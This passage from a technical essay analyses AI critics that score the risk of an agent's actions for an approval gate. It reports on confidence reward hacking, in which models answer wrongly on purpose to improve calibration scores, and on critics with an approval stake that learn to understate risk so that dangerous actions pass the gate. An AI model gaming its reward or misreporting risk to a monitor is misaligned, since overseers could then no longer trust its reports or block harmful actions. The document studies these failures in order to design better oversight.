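| What must be verified | That the agent uses only listed actions and reports its true belief | That approval does not affect the critic's reward, and that the critic knows the risk |
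| What happens to blocked tasks | The delegate carries them out | The system drops them |
| Effect on task reward | None, if the delegate is competent | Blocked tasks earn nothing |

A designer can also combine a separate critic with a delegate. Suppose an engineer repairs each blocked migration, which reduces its risk to 2% and takes 0.3 in labour. Each repaired migration is worth 0.98 - 0.18 - 0.3 = 0.5, so the 20 blocked migrations are worth 10 in total instead of nothing. This makes blocking more attractive, so the break-even threshold falls from 0.1 to 0.05. The designer can lower the threshold without retraining the critic.

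## Whether trained critics report what they believe

Role separation gives the honest report the highest reward, but the critic is a neural network, which does not compare possible reports and pick the best one. Training changes its weights in small steps, and those steps may not lead to honest reports.

Suppose the critic computes a number z and converts it to a harm report r = 1/(1 + e^(-z)), as most classifiers do. Under the logarithmic score, training on a labelled action pushes z in proportion to y - r, where y is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't. If the critic reports 0.05 for a kind of migration that does harm 20% of the time, a harmful migration pushes z up by 0.95 and a harmless one pushes it down by 0.05, so the average push is 0.2 × 0.95 - 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.15 upwards. In general the average push is h - r, where h is the frequency of harm, so it is zero only when the report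 equals that frequency.

The Brier score pushes in the same direction, but with a strength of 2r(1 - r)(h - r). If the critic reports r = 0.001 and the real frequency is h = 0.2, the strength is about 0.0004, compared with 0.199 under the logarithmic score. Training with the Brier score will therefore be much slower to correct a critic that starts out almost certain that a dangerous kind of script is safe, although the best report is the same under both scores.

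A language model that writes its report as text, such as "20%", usually learns by reinforcement learning. The model writes several reports, and the trainer scores them and updates the model to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) points out that this method needs only the outcomes, whereas supervised training would need the correct probability for each answer as a target, which nobody can observe.

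Both methods have limits. If each script appears once in the training data and the critic is large enough to memorise them all, the lowest training loss comes from reporting 1 for every script that did harm and 0 for the rest. Memorising these outcomes doesn't help the critic assess new scripts. A critic that is too small gives the same report for scripts with different risks. A critic trained only on one company's databases has had no training signal about another's.

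### Separate classifiers for answers

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model similar to a separate critic, although it judged answers to questions rather than the harm of actions. They first trained a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 examples from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the examples and both from another third, and rewarded the model only for correct answers.

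A second copy of the base model was then trained to predict whether each answer was right. One version used the logarithmic score and another used the Brier score. The classifier's score did not depend on whether anyone accepted the answer, every answer had a label, and the prediction could not change the label, so premises 2 to 4 of the incentive argument held.

The table compares these classifiers with three other sources of confidence: the answering model's own stated confidence, a linear probe (a very small classifier that reads the answering model's internal activations), and a single model trained to answer and report its confidence together. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the observed share of correct answers, measured here in ten bins. Lower is better in every column. The unfamiliar questions come from six other datasets.

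| Source of the confidence | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Brier loss, HotpotQA | Calibration error, unfamiliar | Brier loss, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering model | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Classifier, logarithmic score | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Classifier, Brier score | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Linear probe | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Single model, trained on both | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

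On HotpotQA the classifiers were much better calibrated than the answering model, but they could not tell right answers from wrong ones very well. Their Brier loss was 0.22. Since 63% of the answers were right, a critic that gave every answer a confidence of 0.63 would have done only slightly worse, with a loss of 0.233. On the unfamiliar questions, where 54% of the answers were right, giving every answer a confidence of 0.54 would have produced a loss of 0.248, and both classifiers did worse than that.

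The results for mathematics were better on familiar problems, where the classifiers' Brier loss was 0.15, compared with about 0.20 for a constant report. On unfamiliar questions it was 0.34 and 0.28, again worse than a constant report. In these experiments, using a proper score and a separate network produced useful reports only on the kind of question that the classifier had trained on. A company that trains a critic on database migrations and uses it to judge network changes is likely to have the same problem.

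The calibration error is also a poor measure of whether a critic is accurate enough for a strict gate. With ten bins, every answer whose reported chance of being wrong is below 10% falls into the same bin. A critic could mix up 0.1% risks and 8% risks within that bin without raising the error, but a gate with t = 0.01 must separate them.

The single model did best on the unfamiliar questions after HotpotQA training. Damani and colleagues offer three possible reasons. The model writes an analysis of its own uncertainty before it gives a number, its reports have to adjust as its answers improve during training, and it can use the same internal representations for answering and for reporting confidence. They tested the first reason by removing the analysis, which raised the calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the ordinary answering model for such an analysis lowered its error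 only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from training with the score.

The third reason, if it is right, is awkward for role separation, because a separate critic does not share those representations.

### When one score trains both the action and the report

If a single model both answers questions and is trained on the accuracy of its confidence reports, it can lower its loss by answering wrongly on purpose. Suppose it has a 40% chance of answering a question correctly. If it reports 40% confidence, its expected Brier loss is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and reports a confidence of 0, its loss is 0, even though the answer is worthless. The confidence report is honest in both cases.

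Damani and colleagues prevent this by adding 1 point for a correct answer. With a probability p of being right, the expected reward for an honest report is then

p - p(1 - p) = p².

The expected score increases with p, so the model maximizes it by giving the answer most likely to be right. The extra point does not depend on the reported confidence, so honest reporting remains optimal and the model gains no stake in approval.

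The logarithmic score does not work with the same bonus, because the model scores higher by answering wrong on purpose whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%. At p = 0.4, for example, an honest report has an expected score of 0.4 - 0.673 = -0.273, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence near 0 scores almost 0.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this *confidence reward hacking* and work out which rewards allow it. To prevent it, a reward must be proper, with more confidence never lowering the reward for a right answer or raising it for a wrong one. A right answer must also earn at least as much as a wrong one as the stated confidence approaches 0. The Brier reward with a bonus of 1 just meets this condition, because both answers earn 0 at that limit. If the designer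 doubles the weight on the Brier loss, a right answer with no confidence earns -1 while a wrong one still earns 0, so the model gains by answering wrongly whenever p is below one half.

Damani and colleagues had tried some rewards that allow such cheating, but saw no clear evidence of it on practical datasets. Tan and colleagues did find models that selectively answered wrongly on such datasets under these rewards, and they report that rewards meeting their conditions resisted this behaviour. It concerns premise 4 because a model that chooses both the answer and the report can change the label used to score its report.

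An actor that shares the critic's accuracy score would have the same incentive. A migration with a 40% risk has an expected Brier loss of 0.24, while a script that is certain to delete the database has an expected loss of zero. The designer therefore has to keep the accuracy score out of the actor's reward and approval out of the critic's.

Tan and colleagues also study which way imperfect models err. One of their rewards gives 1 - r points for a right answer and 1 - r + log r for a wrong one, where r is the reported probability of being wrong. If the real probability is 0.2, reporting 0.1 lowers the expected reward by 0.039, while reporting 0.3 lowers it by only 0.019. A model that can't find the exact probability therefore loses less by overstating it than by understating it. In their experiments, models trained with such rewards tended to be less confident than models trained with the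 others. The asymmetry is useful for a gate, and unlike deliberate exaggeration, it still gives the honest report the highest expected reward.

### Scoring the report after the answer is fixed

A simpler way to stop a model from choosing easy labels is to fix the answer before training the report. Bani-Harouni and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer trivia questions, treated each answer as given, and rewarded only the confidence the model stated for it. They used the logarithmic score, with limits to avoid infinite losses.

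The table gives the results before and after training. The ranking score is the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Questions | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | Ranking score before | Ranking score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (used in training) | 0.346 | 0.023 | 0.586 | 0.859 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 0.448 | 0.115 | 0.508 | 0.665 |
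| CommonsenseQA | 0.282 | 0.293 | 0.543 | 0.639 |

Accuracy on TriviaQA stayed at 63%, so the model did not improve its score by changing its answers. Before training, it gave nearly every answer a confidence of 8 or more out of 10, and afterwards it used a much wider range. Four other models also became better calibrated on TriviaQA, though not equally. Calibration error fell from 0.277 to 0.026 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.533 to 0.148 for the small Qwen-2.5-3B.

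This is good evidence that a language model can learn to express its uncertainty in numbers when the trainer rewards only accuracy. It supports the step from premises 1 and 2 to honest reports, at least on familiar questions. But the same network wrote the answers and the reports, in two separate stages, and there was no gate.

Two details of the set-up would matter more for a safety gate than for trivia. The model could only report whole numbers from 0 to 10, so it could not state a risk between 0 and 10%. The trainers counted an answer as right if its words overlapped enough with a reference answer, so the model learned the probability of a *recorded* match, just as a critic learns the probability of recorded harm.

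The second premise is less secure when a reward model also contributes to the score. Bani-Harouni and colleagues cite a finding by Leng and others that standard reward models rate answers higher when they express high confidence, a bias that turns a reward model into a hidden gate.

### What training does with an approval stake

Lovén and colleagues prove that training by policy gradient pushes an honest reporter towards approval. In policy gradient, a model tries varied outputs and the trainer shifts it towards those that received more reward. They treat each report as an average μ plus random noise, and work out which way training pushes μ when it starts at the honest value h.

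The calculation is short for normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. Let the critic earn the Brier score plus a stake of a whenever its report is at most t. Apart from terms that do not depend on μ, its expected payoff is

-(μ - h)² + a·Φ((t - μ)/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x. The slope with respect to μ is

-2(μ - h) - (a/σ)·φ((t - μ)/σ),

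where φ is the normal density. At μ = h the first term is zero and the second is negative, so training lowers the average harm report. Too high and too low a report lose equally under the Brier score, but only low reports gain approval.

The theorem covers more than normal noise, but it does have conditions:

- the accuracy score is the Brier score;
- a lower harm report never reduces the chance of approval, and some reports have a better chance than others;
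- the noise is symmetric around its average;
- the logarithm of the noise density is concave, which rules out shapes with several peaks;
- the noise can reach any number, including numbers below 0 and above 1.

Under these conditions any positive stake moves the honest average, but the theorem does not determine how far. Take an honest report of h = 0.2, a gate threshold of t = 0.1 and a stake of 0.04. If the reports have a standard deviation of σ = 0.05, about 2.3% of them get through the gate when the average is honest. Training then lowers the average until it settles near 0.07, where almost three quarters of the reports get through. With σ = 0.02, only about one report in 3.5 million gets through at first. The slope pushing the average down is then only about 0.000003, so the average settles within 0.000002 of the honest report. A critic that varies its reports very little may therefore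 never discover that lying is the better policy at this stake.

For a separated critic, a = 0 and the slope is -2(μ - h). The slope is positive when the average report is too low and negative when it is too high, so training moves the average to h from either side. If the critic can tell apart actions with different risks, the model therefore predicts that it will report honestly, even though the same model predicts dishonest reports from a critic with a stake.

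The last condition is a poor fit for real reports, which lie between 0 and 1. Cutting the noise off at those limits can reverse the effect, as in an example by Lovén and colleagues. Converted to harm reports, their example has a belief of 0.8, a threshold of 0.3 and noise with a scale of 0.15 before the cut. Lying becomes the best policy at a stake of 0.25, but the training step from an honest starting point still pushes the report away from approval until the stake reaches about 7.61. The percentages a language model writes are also limited at both ends, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to them.

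A more general result, which does not depend on the noise, applies to a gate whose approval probability changes smoothly. If that probability is changing at the critic's belief, every local maximum of the payoff under the Brier score lies on the approved side of the belief. Any training method that reaches such a maximum will therefore teach the critic to understate risk. This does not hold for a sharp threshold, where a critic that learns in small steps can stay honest.

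### The Best-of-N experiment

Lovén and colleagues tested the effect of a stake without training a network. They used *Best-of-N selection*, in which a model writes N answers and a fixed rule picks one. Their rule rewarded accuracy and approval together, so the experiment measured what such a payoff selects for.

The main model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, worked on 100 tasks whose answers a program could check: 40 in arithmetic, 30 on factual knowledge and 30 in programming. For each task, the researchers sampled up to 32 answers and computed a confidence for each from the average probability the model had given to its own words. They had first asked the model to state its confidence, but it claimed complete certainty for 93% of the selected answers and 95% confidence for the rest, which left almost no variation to analyse.

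If a wrong answer counts as harm, the selection rule gave each answer

-(r - y)² + a if r was at most t, and

-(r - y)² otherwise.

They varied the number of candidates (1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32), the stake a (0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 or 4), and the gate's harm threshold (0.5, 0.3 or 0.1). Running each combination with five random seeds gave 540 configurations. To find which tasks an honest gate should block, they estimated the model's real error rate on each task from 20 separate runs. Between 71 and 74 of the 100 tasks were too risky, depending on the threshold.

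All five predictions passed their tests after a correction for testing several predictions at once. The effect size d is the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| With 32 candidates, the largest stake worsens accuracy compared with no stake | Brier loss rose by 0.113, or 41% (d = 1.10) |
| Understatement on risky tasks grows with the stake | Significant upward trend, which levelled off at stakes of 1 and above |
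| Reports on risky tasks cluster just inside the gate | 65.8% of them lay within 0.1 of the threshold on the approved side, compared with 18.6% without selection (t = 0.3) |
| Understatement is concentrated on tasks that the gate should block | 59 times as large as on other tasks (t = 0.3, d = 5.35) |
| Without a stake, selection improves accuracy | Brier loss fell by 0.277, or 50% (d = 1.31) |

The clustering is the most convincing result because an approval stake should produce exactly this pattern. When the researchers picked answers at random, the clustering disappeared, with 19.2% of reports in the same range, and so did the effect on the Brier loss.

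The largest effect size, 5.35, is much weaker evidence than it looks. Lovén and colleagues caution that calculating it from individual answers makes it larger than calculating it from task averages would, because understatement on the safe tasks is close to zero by construction. More importantly, random selection gave a larger effect size, 6.47. The model was already overconfident on hard tasks, so this contrast would have appeared without any stake.

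Selection lowered the average Brier loss even with a stake. The loss was about 0.55 with no selection, 0.27 with 32 candidates and no stake, and 0.39 with 32 candidates and the largest stake. The selection rule had access to the right answers when choosing among candidates, so it improved accuracy overall, but the stake reduced the improvement.

The stakes were large compared with those in the migration examples. Even the smallest, 0.25, is enough to make a critic facing a gate of 0.3 understate any risk between 0.3 and 0.8. At stakes of 1 or more, approval is worth at least as much as the largest possible Brier loss, which explains why the trend levelled off. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the small, accidental stakes that a designer would find hardest to notice.

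The researchers set their plan before collecting data, but later revised the tests for the first two predictions to match the theory more closely. They disclosed the change and archived both versions. They also repeated all 540 configurations with two other models, gemma2:9b and yi:9b, and all five predictions passed again. The effect size for the first prediction was 0.76 for gemma2:9b and 1.06 for yi:9b. The upward trend with the stake was the weakest result for both models. Yi:9b was a planned substitute for mistral:7b, which too often gave answers that the program could not read.

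A further check changed the selection rule to always prefer the more confident answer among those that passed the gate. The five predictions passed again, but the reports, which had clustered just inside the gates at 0.5 and 0.3, moved further towards complete confidence. An auditor who looks only for a cluster at the threshold could therefore miss a critic whose reward favours confidence in general.

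The experiment tests what happens when premise 2 fails, so that the score is not the critic's only payoff. It does not test a separate critic guarding real actions. No network learned from the payoff, the same model produced the answers and the confidences, and the gate did not stop anything from running. The runs without a stake do not test a separate critic either, because the rule selected the answer along with the report. Lovén and colleagues say it remains open whether the same patterns appear when a model is trained by gradient methods, and they tested no model larger than nine billion parameters with the gate.

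### Training a solver and an auditor together

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) comes closer to a working system, in which a solver model writes code and an auditor model reviews it. If the auditor flags the code, a slower and more reliable process decides who was right, and both models receive rewards or penalties. A small share of unflagged code also gets checked, so the auditor can't avoid penalties by staying silent.

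A third component, the controller, adjusts the rewards during training. It makes small random changes to them and keeps moving them in the direction that improves results. The best version of this method reduced the number of confidently submitted wrong solutions by about 32% compared with the strongest main baseline. The baselines used the same computing power. One kept the rewards fixed at the setting the controller had chosen most often, and another trained the solver alone.

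The auditor outputs a flag rather than a probability, and the penalties are not a proper score, so the result does not show whether an auditor would report its belief. The result is more relevant to premises 3 and 5. The random checks supply labels for cases that the auditor would otherwise have hidden, much like random trials of vetoed actions. The simplest version of the theory also assumes that the slower process always reaches the right verdict. Because the controller keeps changing the rewards, the auditor learns under a series of rules rather than one the designer fixed in advance. Changing the rewards may be a good way to find useful ones, but the argument for honest reports would apply only after the controller had stopped changing them, and only if it had settled on a strictly proper score.

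### The missing test

None of these experiments trains a separate critic on harm labels with a proper score and then lets its reports block an agent's actions. Lovén and colleagues prove their result on role separation but leave the training procedure, the architecture and any guarantee of convergence to future work. Damani and colleagues rewarded their classifiers with a proper score but did not use their reports to block actions. The Best-of-N experiment included a payoff for passing the gate, but it had no separate critic.

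A direct test could start with two copies of one critic and a set of scripts that researchers can run repeatedly in a simulated database. One copy would learn from the Brier score alone and the other from the same score plus a small approval stake. The gate would block scripts during the test, so labels would go missing as they would in practice. An actor would keep learning to get its scripts approved. The researchers could then compare each report with the script's real risk.

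Measuring that risk would take more runs than the experiments so far have used. Twenty runs of a script with a 10% risk give an estimate with a standard error of 0.067, so the script could easily appear to have a risk of 5% or 15%. The experiments would need 900 runs per script to reduce the standard error to 0.01, and far more for a gate at 0.001.
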